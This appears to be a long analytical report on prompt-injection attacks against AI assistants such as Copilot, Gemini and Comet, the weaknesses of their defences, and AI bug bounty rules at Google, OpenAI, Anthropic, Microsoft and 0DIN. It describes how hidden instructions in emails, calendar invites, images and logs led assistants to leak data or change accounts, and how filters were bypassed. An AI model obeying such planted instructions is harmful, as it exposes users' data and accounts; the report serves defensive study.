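Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that both records describe a flaw that an attacker can exploit over a network without privileges or any action by the user. The Next Web reports that Microsoft assigned SearchLeak a public vulnerability number on 4 June 2026 and rated it critical on Microsoft's own scale.

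No reward is publicly known for any of the seven cases. Nassi's team used Google's bounty program, and Google thanked them in a statement for submissions "managed through this program", but neither mentions a payment. Ravia and Varonis don't mention one from Microsoft either. The finders may have been paid and chosen not to say so, so these cases can't be used to work out what an injection is worth.

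### No known victims, and no failure rate

Microsoft told Aim that EchoLeak had affected no customers. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) call it a "real-world" exploit and the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the product was real and the theft was a demonstration. A reader who sees only the paper's title could easily conclude that criminals had used the exploit.

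ShadowLeak has no known victims either. This is moderately reassuring, but it depends heavily on what is in the AI companies' own records. If an agent sends stolen data from its maker's servers, the victim's employer can't see the transfer, and the AI company won't find earlier attacks unless it searches its old records.

Case reports also omit most failed attacks. A researcher who tries 50 injections and gets one to work will publish only that one, so the number of reports doesn't indicate how often an attack succeeds. Nassi's team recorded videos of their attacks but gave no success rates. A product with many published flaws may be less secure than its rivals, or it may just attract more researchers because it has more users or a larger bounty.

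Many of the finders also sell related products. Aim markets a product that it says protects against the type of flaw it found in Copilot, and Brave, where Chaikin and Sahib work, makes a browser that competes with Comet. These interests are a reason to be cautious about claims that an attack is unprecedented. Aim coined the term "LLM scope violation" for the pattern in EchoLeak, where instructions from outside a company make the model use data from inside it. Willison (2025) doubted that the pattern was new or needed its own name.

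The technical findings are harder to dismiss, because the affected companies usually had to reproduce them before fixing them. In its statement on the calendar attack, Google says it reran the original prompts and many variations to test its fixes. The reports are good evidence that an attack worked on a particular version of a product, but they can't show how common such attacks are or how many people were at risk.

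### Why one repair leaves room for the next attack

After the first calendar attack, Google strengthened three defences. A content classifier scans what Gemini reads for malicious instructions. Link checks remove suspicious web addresses from its answers. Users must also confirm sensitive operations, such as controlling a device or acting across several applications.

Each defence covers a different stage, so an attacker has to get past several of them. But a classifier relies on wording, and the same instruction can be worded in many ways. EchoLeak got past Microsoft's classifier because its instructions were worded as if for a human reader. According to Android Authority, Miggo's instructions also resembled ordinary language rather than malicious code. Ravia adds that developers have few good collections of real injections to train classifiers on.

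Restricting links and images works regardless of how the attacker words the instructions. In 2024, Google fixed the leak in AI Studio by displaying image code as text instead of loading the image. But such a rule only blocks the cases it covers. Copilot's link filter missed one way of writing a link, and its later image filter ran too late. Both times, the list of approved domains included a service that would contact any address it was given.

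A confirmation step requires a person to approve the model's action, whether the hostile text arrived in an email or a picture. Trail of Bits recommends it especially for sensitive actions triggered by text in an image. The firm also recommends that products show users the exact image the model receives, or limit the size of uploads so that images don't need to be shrunk. A preview would expose text that appears after shrinking, but it would do little against the faint text in the Comet attack, which users can miss even though it is visible on their screens.

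Confirmation fails if someone has switched it off, as in the Zapier configuration, and probably gets weaker if an assistant asks so often that people approve without reading. It also can't protect against a misleading answer, such as the one in the YouTube case, because there is no action to approve.

Nassi and colleagues tried to estimate how much a fuller set of defences would help. They scored how easy an attack is on six factors: equipment, expertise, opportunity, knowledge of the target, preparation time and action by the victim. Each factor gets between 0 points (very hard for the attacker) and 3 (easy), and the average gives the likelihood. By the paper's definitions, most of their attacks score

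(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 2.5

which counts as "very likely". With the proposed defences in place, they expect

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 ≈ 1.2

which falls just inside the "unlikely" band. These scores measure ease, not how often attacks happen. The lower figure also rests on the assumption that an attacker would then need a cluster of expensive processors, expert knowledge of AI, details of the defences and several months of work. The researchers didn't test this, and Google hasn't said that it adopted the whole set.

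One of their proposals is to run each request twice, with and without the outside material, and ask the user to confirm if the assistant would act differently. This would catch an invitation that makes the assistant open a window, since a user who only asked about her meetings wouldn't expect that. It would also interrupt legitimate tasks, such as adding the appointments in an email to a calendar, where the result should depend on the email.

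Researchers at Tenable injected instructions into Google products through log entries, which Gemini summarised for system administrators, and through a victim's search history, which Gemini used to personalise results. Tenable's *HackedGPT* reports seven flaws and attack techniques in ChatGPT. Developers can block each of these routes, but any new source that an assistant reads may become another.

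A weakness in one product can also persist in a related one, as happened with Microsoft's Copilot. Varonis first put instructions into a link in its Reprompt attack on the consumer version. Its researchers were surprised that the technique also worked in the business version, where they had expected stricter safeguards.

None of these repairs gives instructions and data separate channels. Reddy and Gujral argue that a strict separation inside the prompt could have blocked EchoLeak. They suggest marking text from outside senders and telling the model never to follow commands in it. But this works only if the model obeys the marking, and existing role labels have the same weakness.

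Keeping outside text away from private data altogether would be a more dependable separation, but it would make the assistant considerably less useful. An employee who asks Copilot to prepare her for a customer meeting may need it to read the customer's emails together with her company's internal notes, and EchoLeak exploited this combination.

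## Google's rules: what an injection report earns

No reward is publicly known for any of those attacks, but Google publishes the amounts it will pay. Since October 2025 it has run a separate AI Vulnerability Reward Program (AI VRP), which bases rewards mainly on what an attack does to a victim. Google pays up to $20,000, before bonuses, for a report of an injection that alters someone's account. It does not pay for jailbreaks, even when they produce dangerous answers.

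### From fake reviews to prompt injections

The AI program grew out of a bounty for abuse risks, which are product features that people can misuse even though they work as designed. One of Google's examples is manipulating a rating on Google Maps with masses of fake reviews that its systems fail to detect. Google added these risks to its general VRP in 2018. Henson and Hupa (2020) announced higher rewards in *Announcing new reward amounts for abuse risk researchers* and reported that the program had identified more than 750 such risks.

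Google often can't remove a feature that can be abused, because people rely on it, so the company has to build protections around it. An assistant that reads email from strangers poses much the same problem.

Google extended its bounties to generative AI on 26 October 2023, as Richardson and Hansen (2023), in *Acting on our commitment to safe and secure AI*, announced. Three months earlier, it and other companies had made voluntary commitments on AI at the White House. The criteria that Google (2023) published the same day included these:

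| Kind of attack | Eligible for a reward | Not eligible |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt attacks | Injections that the victim can't see and that change her account or assets; injections into tools whose output decides something that directly affects users | Jailbreaks and false answers in the finder's own session |
| Extraction of training data | Sensitive, non-public items | Public or harmless items |
| Manipulation of the model, for example through its training data | Cases where the model's output changes a victim's account or data | Other cases |
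| Adversarial perturbation (inputs that reliably produce a very unexpected output) | Errors in a security control that an attacker can exploit | Errors with no plausible route to harm |
| Model theft | The exact architecture or weights of a confidential model | Inexact copies, or models that aren't confidential |

Google also ruled out harmful uses of an AI product that other tools already make possible, such as getting an answer available online. Anthropic later applied similar reasoning in its severity scale, where a jailbreak got no credit for help that attackers could find elsewhere.

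The 2023 criteria were less clear about stolen data. An injection that sent a victim's mail to a stranger would not necessarily change her account or influence a decision about her. It would probably have qualified under a general clause covering any clear security or abuse issue, but the finder had to work that out. Parsons and Bennett, writing for Google in 2025, admitted that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear", according to TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties*.

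Payments under the Abuse VRP depended on an attack's impact and its probability. To judge impact, Google considered privacy violations, financial loss, other harm to users and how many people were at risk. It rated an attack as less probable if the attacker first needed something, such as access to the victim's device, or if the victim was likely to notice. An attack rated high for both could earn up to $13,337. Medium ratings for both earned $1,337, and low ratings for both earned public credit but no money.

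### Eight categories and three product tiers

On 6 October 2025, Kotsovinos and Flynn announced that Google was moving AI flaws from the Abuse VRP into a separate program (*How we're securing the AI frontier*, 2025). A flaw belongs in the new program if interaction with a language model or another generative system is an integral part of it (*Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*, Infosecurity Magazine). An ordinary programming error on Gemini's website would presumably still belong in the general VRP.

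Google used to have separate reward tables for security and abuse. It now has one panel, which pays the highest amount that either kind of flaw would justify, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Finders therefore don't have to guess whether a hijacked assistant counts as a security flaw or an abuse risk.

The amount also depends on the product. Google's flagship tier contains the AI features in Search, the Gemini apps and the main Workspace applications, such as Gmail, Drive, Meet and Calendar. The standard tier contains AI Studio, the coding agent Jules and the less central Workspace applications. Most other AI features in Google products fall into a third tier, called "other".

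| Category | What the attacker achieves | Highest base reward at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 in flagship products, $15,000 in standard ones |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Gets sensitive information out without the user's approval | $15,000 in flagship and standard products, $10,000 in others |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web code that other users see on a Google-branded site, with no warning that a user supplied it | $5,000 |
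| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass | Gets at less sensitive data that should be off limits | Below $5,000 |
| Unauthorised use | Switches on server features without permission | Below $5,000 |
| Cross-user denial of service | Persistently blocks a service for other people | Below $5,000, and $100 in standard products |

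The $5,000 limits come from Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* and, for context manipulation, from Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Google labels the categories S1 (rogue actions), S2 and A1 to A6. The letters apparently stand for security and abuse, which would explain why rewards drop so much after the first two rows.

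Google now treats stolen data as its own category, which settles the main doubt about the 2023 criteria. Rewards for it depend less on the product than rewards for rogue actions do. A leak from AI Studio can earn as much as one from Gmail, but a rogue action in AI Studio earns up to $5,000 less than one in Gmail.

Google has paid more for some conventional flaws with similar results. Its general rules of early 2025 offered up to $31,337 for a logic error that exposed users' confidential information on the most sensitive domains, about twice the AI program's top base reward for a leak. One plausible reason is that an attacker can often exploit a logic error directly, whereas a hidden instruction works only if the victim's assistant reads and follows it. The $20,000 for a rogue action matches what the same rules offered for running an attacker's code in a victim's browser on those domains,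 which seems reasonable because in both cases the attacker acts with the victim's access.

### How one report can reach $30,000

The panel adjusts the base reward for the quality and novelty of the report. Google took both multipliers from its general VRP and put the maximum for a single report at $30,000, according to its launch post, as quoted in VPNHub's *Google launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program*. The maximum is exactly 1.5 times the top base reward:

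$20,000 × 1.5 = $30,000

The early-2025 rules used three quality levels. A good report earned the base reward and needed most of the following: an accurate description, a quick demonstration of the attack, steps for reproducing it reliably and a short analysis of its impact. A report that also explained the root cause and proposed a fix or an effective mitigation earned 1.5 times the base. Weaker reports earned half the base. Those rules listed no novelty bonus, so Google evidently added it later. It isn't clear how quality and novelty now divide the extra 50%.

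People who report prompt injections may struggle to meet these standards. It is hard to promise that an attack will reproduce reliably when a model's answers vary, and no outsider can fix the part of the root cause that lies in the model itself. They can still identify a weakness that Google's engineers can repair in the product around the model, such as a missing confirmation step or an approved domain that forwards requests to any address.

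She should also demonstrate as much harm as she safely can, using her own accounts. Under its general rules, Google judged a report's quality by the impact it demonstrated rather than by what might be possible. The panel does start from the most dangerous scenario its members can think of, according to Google's *Our Rewards Philosophy*. Under the general rules, Google could also pay more to finders who had overlooked how serious a flaw was. But if an injection only changes the wording of an answer, the panel can't be sure that it could also get past the link filter and the confirmation step unless the finder has tested those defences.

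### One hidden instruction in an email

Suppose a stranger emails a Gmail user a message with hidden instructions, and the user later asks Gemini to summarise her inbox. The stranger has several versions of the instructions, and each gets a different result.

The first version of the instruction makes the summary sound gloomy. This is an indirect injection, but the result fits none of the eight categories. The user has lost no data and her account is unchanged. If the instruction instead made a lasting change to Gemini's memory, so that every later answer was gloomy, the finder could argue that it counts as context manipulation.

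In a more serious version, Gemini summarises the user's mail and sends the summary to the stranger's account. Google gave this as an example of data exfiltration, according to OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*. In the last version, Gemini adds a rule to the user's account that forwards all future mail to the stranger. That is a rogue action, like Google's example of an injection that makes Google Home unlock a door.

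The table assumes that the panel awards the full base reward, and that the lowest quality multiplier is still 0.5.

| What the instruction does | Category | Base reward | With a multiplier of 0.5 | With a multiplier of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the tone of one summary | None | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Changes the tone of all later answers | Context manipulation | $5,000 | $2,500 | $7,500 |
| Sends her mail to the stranger | Sensitive data exfiltration | $15,000 | $7,500 | $22,500 |
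| Adds a forwarding rule to her account | Rogue action | $20,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

In the last two rows, the quality of the report affects the reward more than the category does. A poor report of the forwarding rule earns $10,000, while a good report of the leak earns $15,000 and an excellent one $22,500. Someone who has found the leak may earn more by documenting it thoroughly than by spending another week turning it into a rogue action.

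Under the old Abuse VRP grid, the leak would have earned at most $13,337, or $3,133.70 to $5,000 if the panel had rated its impact high but its probability medium. The new table has no column for probability, but it may still affect the reward. The panel for the general VRP could reduce a reward if an attack required a lot of interaction from the victim or was nearly impossible to exploit in practice. If the AI panel does the same, an instruction that works only after the user asks a particular question and then replies "thanks" could earn less than the table shows.

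Under the Abuse VRP rules, the panel could also split one report into several bugs or pay a single reward for several closely related reports. Ten wordings of the same hidden instruction would therefore probably have earned one reward, particularly if one fix stopped them all.

### What has changed since the launch

The changes reported up to November 2026 affect Google's other bounty programs more than its AI reward table. Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its open-source program on 1 October 2026 (Help Net Security, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, 2026). A month later, it introduced a $250,000 reward, more than eight times the maximum for any AI report, for architectural flaws in Google Cloud that give an attacker full administrative control (Arghire, *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, 2026).

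Outsiders could learn more about injections from a change in Google's disclosure policy. According to Google's *Expanding Transparency*, the company will automatically publish reports submitted to the Google & Alphabet VRP on or after 1 December 2026 if they earn at least $10,000. It will wait at least 30 days after the fix and 7 days after telling the finder about the reward. Finders can stay anonymous and propose edits. Google exempts reports from special events and grants that may involve unreleased products.

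The announcement names only the Google & Alphabet VRP, so it is unclear whether AI VRP reports count. If they do, the threshold will favour the most serious attacks. In the email example, Google would publish the forwarding-rule report whatever its quality, since even a poor one earns exactly $10,000. It would publish the leak report only if it was good enough to avoid the low multiplier. Reports of context manipulation, phishing and model theft would stay private, because they earn at most $7,500.

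### Why jailbreaks go to the feedback button

Google excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems from its bounties, as SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine both report. Read literally, this would rule out injections that leak mail or unlock a door, which Google lists as qualifying bugs, so the exclusion of prompt injections makes sense only if it means direct ones. Alignment problems are cases where a model behaves in ways its developer didn't intend, with or without an attacker.

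In its 2024 review of the program's first year, Google defended excluding jailbreaks by saying that their impact is hard to assess, duplicates are hard to recognise and the supply may be infinite. In 2025, it added that a bounty is not "the right format for addressing content-related issues", including jailbreaks and other unwanted content, and asked finders to use the feedback function inside each product. Kotsovinos and Flynn say this function records details such as the model version and the user's context. Google's safety teams need these details to diagnose the behaviour and plan training that changes the model as a whole.

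This division was less clear in 2024, when Google encouraged people to send detailed reports to its bounty site first. The feedback buttons were an additional route for journalists, academics and security researchers, who could use an exception in Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

### Does this leave the model's weaknesses unpaid?

Researchers had repeatedly asked Google to include jailbreaks, and they have a reasonable case. Under the current rules, someone who discovers a general way to make Gemini follow hidden instructions earns nothing until they find a product in which it causes damage. Google can then fix that product and leave the method working elsewhere, as the repeated attacks through calendars and links suggest.

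The incentives are worse for a universal jailbreak. The finder can report it to Google through the feedback function for no reward, publish it, or sell it to someone who wants to use it. Google can still learn of the flaw through feedback, but it offers no financial reason to spend weeks looking for one.

Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks also apply less well to universal ones. Engineers can try a universal jailbreak on a fixed set of forbidden requests and measure how many it unblocks. Anthropic's severity scale and 0DIN's formula both include this kind of breadth, so a score doesn't have to depend on an identifiable victim. Google argues that it needs certain metadata, but a bounty form could ask for that too. In 2024, Google planned to explore safe ways to collect such data for bounty reports.

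Duplicate reports are a more serious problem. Hidden instructions, like jailbreaks, can be worded in endless ways, but engineers can group injection reports by the product weakness that let the instructions do harm. If two emails leak data through the same image loader, one fix stops both. Two jailbreaks may share only the model's incomplete safety training, so engineers have no such fix to group them by.

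Cost is probably the best argument for Google's choice not to pay for jailbreaks. If the supply of jailbreaks is practically unlimited, Google could keep paying for new ones without making the model much harder to break. Software that generates jailbreaks automatically would add to the problem, since each report takes staff time even when it earns nothing. By contrast, paying for a report of leaked mail usually leads to a specific fix.

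These arguments justify refusing to pay for every new wording, but they don't rule out a smaller offer limited to universal jailbreaks on a few very dangerous subjects, with a fixed test and a fixed budget. In 2024, Google planned a step in this direction, with grants for selected researchers to study jailbreaks, partly to learn how to rate their impact and recognise duplicates. Kotsovinos and Flynn did not mention the grants when they announced the new program a year later.

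### Where a picture falls under the rules

These rules treat an attack in a picture the same as one in text. If a user uploads a visual cipher to Gemini and gets instructions for making a weapon, she has jailbroken her own session, and her report belongs in the feedback function. The same applies to an optimised image, even if it took months to make and gets Gemini to answer hundreds of requests it would otherwise refuse. A picture used for a direct injection also earns nothing, unless it exposes other people's data or has another result Google pays for.

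Under Google's 2023 criteria, an optimised image could earn a bounty only as an adversarial perturbation. It could qualify if it reliably fooled a security control and an attacker could exploit the error, but not if it only made a model mislabel a cat as a toaster. None of the eight current categories is defined by perturbation, so a finder would now need to show what fooling the control let her do, such as read someone else's files.

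Google treats the stranger's poster, with its faint instructions, like the email. If the poster makes Gemini forward a user's correspondence, that is data exfiltration, worth up to $15,000 in a flagship product. If it makes Gemini change the user's account settings, that is a rogue action, worth up to $20,000. The finder has to show that a stranger could get the victim's assistant to process the picture, because uploading it to the finder's own chat proves only that the model follows the text.

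That requirement could reduce the reward for attacks like Trail of Bits' image-scaling demonstration against Gemini CLI. The leak of calendar data matches a category that Google pays for, but a panel could object that the user had to supply the picture, and blame part of the leak on the Zapier configuration that approved every action in advance. The report would be stronger if the picture had reached Gemini through an email and actions still required confirmation.

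A stranger's picture could also make the assistant insult the user or give her forbidden instructions. This attack doesn't leak her data or change her account, so Google would probably treat it as a content issue and pay the finder nothing. Unlike a jailbreak in the finder's own session, though, it gives the victim content she never asked for.

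## Other companies' rules: paying for jailbreaks or only for consequences

Most public bounties, including Google's, exclude jailbreaks, but some companies buy them in other ways. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public Safety Bug Bounty but pays for those concerning biology in a private program. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is also private and limited to biology. Mozilla's 0DIN buys jailbreaks of other companies' models. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* requires a security impact on someone other than the attacker.

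The table compares the main programs. OpenAI's $7,500 limit comes from the program's rules, as reported in SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

| Program | What qualifies | Proof required | Maximum reward | Who may take part | What finders may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Injections that hijack a victim's agent, and other abuse risks | An injection must work at least half the time | $7,500 | The public | No terms in the announcement |
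| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Answers to a fixed set of questions | $50,000 | Accepted applicants | Prompts, outputs and findings are confidential |
| Anthropic Model Safety | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Detailed answers to a set of harmful questions | $35,000 | Accepted applicants | Only that the program exists and that they took part |
| Anthropic public bounty | Flaws in infrastructure and code | A working demonstration | None given in the policy | The public | Details, once Anthropic agrees in writing |
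| Microsoft Copilot | Flaws that affect other users' security | Must work on the latest version | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | The public | Microsoft's coordinated disclosure policy applies |
| 0DIN | Jailbreaks and other model flaws, and injections that cause unauthorised actions | Details that 0DIN can validate | $15,000 | People without business ties to Mozilla or the product's maker | 0DIN publishes the flaw itself, with optional credit |

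### OpenAI's 50% rule

OpenAI opened its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026 for risks that fall outside its definition of a security vulnerability. To qualify as a third-party injection, an attacker's text must make a victim's agent do something harmful or leak sensitive information, and it must work at least 50% of the time. OpenAI will consider other harmful actions by its agents if the harm is plausible and material. The program also covers leaks of proprietary information about a model's reasoning and ways around account bans.

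The 50% rule helps with the unreproducible reports that Google's engineers described, but it still leaves some luck in borderline cases. Suppose engineers make ten independent attempts and accept an attack that succeeds at least five times. An attack with a true success rate of 60% would pass 83% of the time, and one with a true rate of 40% would pass 37% of the time.

The rule is a poor guide to danger, though, because an attack that is easy to repeat doesn't need to be reliable. An injection that works one time in ten falls far short of what the rule requires. But if a stranger could send 20 emails, each with an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

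OpenAI can move reports between its safety and security bounties, so a finder's reward may also depend heavily on which team handles the report. The company raised its security rewards on 2 November 2026, and a critical flaw in ChatGPT, the coding agent Codex or the API can now earn a base reward of $30,000, or $100,000 if it is exceptional, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

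Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* cites OpenAI's example of a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click. The reward for it would rise from $6,500 to $51,577, including bonuses. An injection that hijacks an agent with access to the victim's mail could do similar damage but would earn at most $7,500 if the report stayed in the safety program.

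### Biology jailbreaks by application

OpenAI's private campaigns began with ChatGPT agent. The *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), published on 17 July, invited researchers to find one prompt that would get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical risks. In September, the *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) set a ten-question test for the next model. By April 2026, the test had five questions, all on biology. The *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person whose prompt got answers to all five in a new chat without triggering moderation.

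A prompt has to work on every question to earn the full reward, so the number of questions matters. If a prompt had an independent 80% chance of working on each question, it would work on all of them 33% of the time with five questions and 11% of the time with ten. OpenAI may have made the five questions harder, so this doesn't prove that the test became easier. A dangerous prompt that reliably worked on only four of the five questions would miss the full reward and qualify only for a smaller payment at OpenAI's discretion.

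On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the campaign into an ongoing private program and doubled the reward to $50,000. GPT-5.6 has been the only model in scope since 27 July. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and sign a non-disclosure agreement if OpenAI accepts them.

Anthropic started paying for universal jailbreaks a year before OpenAI's first biology campaign. Its first announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, gives an application deadline of Friday, 16 August but no year. The announcement dates from 2024, since Anthropic (2025) wrote in May 2025 that the program had been announced "last summer".

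| Date | Maximum reward | Subjects | What finders attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | $15,000 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks | Safeguards that Anthropic had not yet released |
| May 2025 | $25,000 | The same four kinds of weapon, without cyberattacks | Unreleased classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| March 2026 | $35,000 | Biological threats | Classifiers on the latest deployed model |

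The last date is the date of the program's help page, so the increase to $35,000 could have come earlier. The 2025 program ended on 18 May. Four days later, Anthropic moved its participants to a new program for Claude Opus 4.

Anthropic narrowed the range of subjects as it raised the reward. The current program covers Constitutional Classifiers, Anthropic's name for safety classifiers trained from a written list of what to allow and block. Accepted participants receive the harmful questions and free access to a model with the current classifiers. Anthropic pays more for more detailed and accurate answers, so even a jailbreak that works on every question may earn less than $35,000.

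Anthropic also offered a larger prize for a universal jailbreak in a public challenge. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, the first participant to pass all eight levels with different jailbreaks could earn $10,000, and the first to pass them all with a single jailbreak could earn $20,000.

### Anthropic's public bounty and the Fable 5 channel

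Anthropic's public program on HackerOne has almost the opposite scope. In its policy of 7 May 2026, Anthropic limits rewards to flaws in its infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and false answers, and asks people to report them by email instead. Reports must include a working demonstration, and Anthropic pays only one reward for several flaws with the same cause.

The policy doesn't mention prompt injection by name. If an injected instruction made Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run a command without the user's permission, the finder could presumably report a flaw in the permission check. But Anthropic was already working on a broader fix and warned that it would probably close such reports as duplicates. Anthropic also holds users responsible for some damage if they have told Claude Code to accept all edits automatically.

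After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic opened a channel on HackerOne where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks for review. Quartz (2026) reported the plan when the US government lifted its controls, and Anthropic announced the launch soon afterwards. The announcement doesn't mention a reward. El lado del mal calls the channel a bug bounty and contrasts it with ChatGPT's bounty, which still excluded jailbreaks.

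Anthropic's description of its classifiers suggests which jailbreaks should count. The classifiers are meant to block ransomware, malware development and the automatic generation of exploits, as well as searches for flaws that other widely available models can't find. A jailbreak that only gets Fable 5 to find flaws those models can also find would interest Anthropic much less, although the classifiers block many such requests as a precaution. They are also meant to block ordinary bug bounty work, because a break-in looks much the same whether or not the target has agreed to it.

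Anthropic excludes techniques for extracting a system prompt, since it publishes its own prompts. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for them either. 0DIN has a $100 price for prompt extraction but marks it "N/A" for every model on its list.

### Microsoft's prices by result

Microsoft sets its Copilot bounties by the type and severity of the flaw and the quality of the report. A high-quality report of a critical flaw earns $30,000 if the flaw allows code injection and $12,000 if it leaks information. The "inference manipulation" category, which judging by its name should include attacks on how the model responds to a request, pays at most $8,000.

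If a report fits several categories, Microsoft pays only the highest of the amounts. Someone who has hijacked Copilot's answer therefore has a strong reason to find out what else the hijack allows. If the injection could also run code, for example, it might be worth almost four times as much.

Moderate-severity flaws have also qualified since February 2025, when Microsoft's *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) announced rewards of up to $5,000 for them. Only certain conventional flaws can earn that much. In the current table, a moderate case of inference manipulation earns between $250 and $1,000.

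Microsoft doesn't normally pay for an injection that affects only the attacker. It accepts reports of harmful content through the same portal, under the label "AI derived harm", but pays no bounty for them. It tells people who find flaws in OpenAI's models to report them to OpenAI. Someone who finds a general jailbreak while using Copilot could earn nothing from either company, because OpenAI's public program excludes jailbreaks and its private one covers only biology.

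These rules apply to the consumer version of Copilot. EchoLeak and SearchLeak affected the business version, for which Microsoft ran a dedicated bounty only from 17 February to 18 March 2026, for researchers in a live hacking event. Someone who reported a flaw at another time might still receive an award under Microsoft's standard policy, but would have no comparable price list to consult beforehand.

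### What 0DIN buys from outsiders

0DIN accepts reports of flaws in models made by Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and others. It treats flaws in a model separately from flaws in an application, where an injection counts only if it lets someone read, change or run something without authorisation. Finders can send a short summary first, and 0DIN promises to tell them within three business days whether the flaw is in scope and roughly how much it would pay.

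The price list in 0DIN's *Program Scope* offers $500 to $1,000 for jailbreaking a model's guardrails and $15,000 for extracting its weights. The terms of 2 October 2026 would allow up to $5,000 for the most serious jailbreaks. For most of the Anthropic and xAI models on its list, 0DIN won't buy a jailbreak that only produces information about illegal drugs.

Google excludes jailbreaks partly because of duplicate reports. Duplicates are less of a problem for 0DIN because it pays for a limited number. For a low-severity flaw worth $500, the first finder receives $500, the second $250 and the third $100. Later finders only share the credit, so 0DIN never pays more than $850 for the flaw. For more serious flaws, people who report the same thing within seven days split the reward.

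The companies responsible for the products usually pay more for injections than 0DIN does. For a report of hidden text that makes an assistant send private data to a stranger, Google offers up to $15,000 before bonuses, Microsoft up to $12,000 if it classes the leak as critical, and OpenAI up to $7,500. 0DIN normally rates such a leak as low or medium severity at first, which limits the payment to $2,500.

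0DIN is more useful to someone with an ordinary jailbreak that nobody else will buy, but its standard price is only 1% to 2% of the $50,000 that OpenAI offers for a universal jailbreak on biology. The two aren't equivalent, because OpenAI also requires the finder to avoid its moderation. But the price difference suggests that buyers consider ordinary jailbreaks plentiful and those that defeat the strongest safeguards rare.

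### Paying for harm or for general bypasses

A company that pays only for demonstrated harm to a user, as Google does, can usually make a specific repair in response to a report. The rule covers any method of attack, so it doesn't need to change when attackers move from emails to calendar invitations. OpenAI applies a similar test to reports outside its listed categories, which must show a direct path to user harm and have a discrete fix.

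Jailbreaks seldom have such a remedy, as OpenAI argued when it opened its first bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reports that the company sent model-safety issues to a separate form because investigating them took extensive specialist research.

The argument for paying for general bypasses is that some harms can't be demonstrated safely. A finder can show that an attack forwards mail by using two of her own accounts, but she can't safely show that instructions for a biological weapon work. If a company waited for a victim, the evidence would come too late. Engineers can instead check whether a bypass gets the model to answer a fixed set of dangerous questions, which is an imperfect substitute for evidence of harm but doesn't hurt anyone.

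Safety classifiers also weaken the objection that jailbreaks can't be fixed. A classifier is separate from the model, so developers can retrain it on a reported technique without retraining the model, as Anthropic did after the Amazon report. This may be why Anthropic's paid program is specifically about defeating classifiers. The next technique may still get through, but each paid report can lead to a fix.

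Anthropic also avoids paying for every rewording of the same jailbreak by requiring each one to be new and universal. But a narrow technique that extracts one exceptionally dangerous answer might then earn little.

Selecting participants by experience can also exclude the amateurs who, according to Shen and colleagues, posted the first versions of most of the jailbreaks, because they may have little to put on an application. Anthropic partly compensates by letting anyone report universal jailbreaks on biological threats that they find on public forums, though its announcement doesn't promise payment for these reports.

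0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines, we already had 11* makes a different case for buying jailbreaks. It argues that a model's resilience depends less on one famous bypass than on how many known techniques still work. A broad collection would help track that number, even if each jailbreak in it were minor. But 0DIN's business is collecting jailbreaks, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

OpenAI and Anthropic use both policies, which seems better than relying on either alone. Paying for consequences works well for injections because testers can produce the consequences safely. In biology, the same policy would leave the worst cases without a reward. Cyberattacks fall in between, since a tester can run an exploit against her own server but can't show how many other systems a jailbreak would expose. Anthropic included cyber jailbreaks in 2024, left them out in 2025 and opened a separate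 channel in 2026.

### Pictures are missing from the scope

None of these programs names image inputs as a category. 0DIN lists DALL-E 3, which generates images, but it has no separate price for attacks that use an image as input. Under Microsoft's rules, eligibility depends on an attack's effect, so a poster that made Copilot leak someone's data should qualify just as an email would.

OpenAI's rules are less clear about attacks through images, because their injection category refers to "attacker text". Faint writing in a picture is text, but an optimised image may contain no text that a person could read. Someone who found such an attack could report it under the broader category for harmful actions by agents, which doesn't specify how the attack is delivered.

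The biology programs could treat picture jailbreaks differently. OpenAI's April rules require one universal prompt. An optimised image that worked with every question might qualify, if the test accepts images, but a visual cipher needs a new picture for each request. Anthropic asks for a "generalized technique", which fits a visual cipher better. Neither company has published a ruling on picture jailbreaks, so a researcher would have to ask before spending weeks on one.

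### The price of silence

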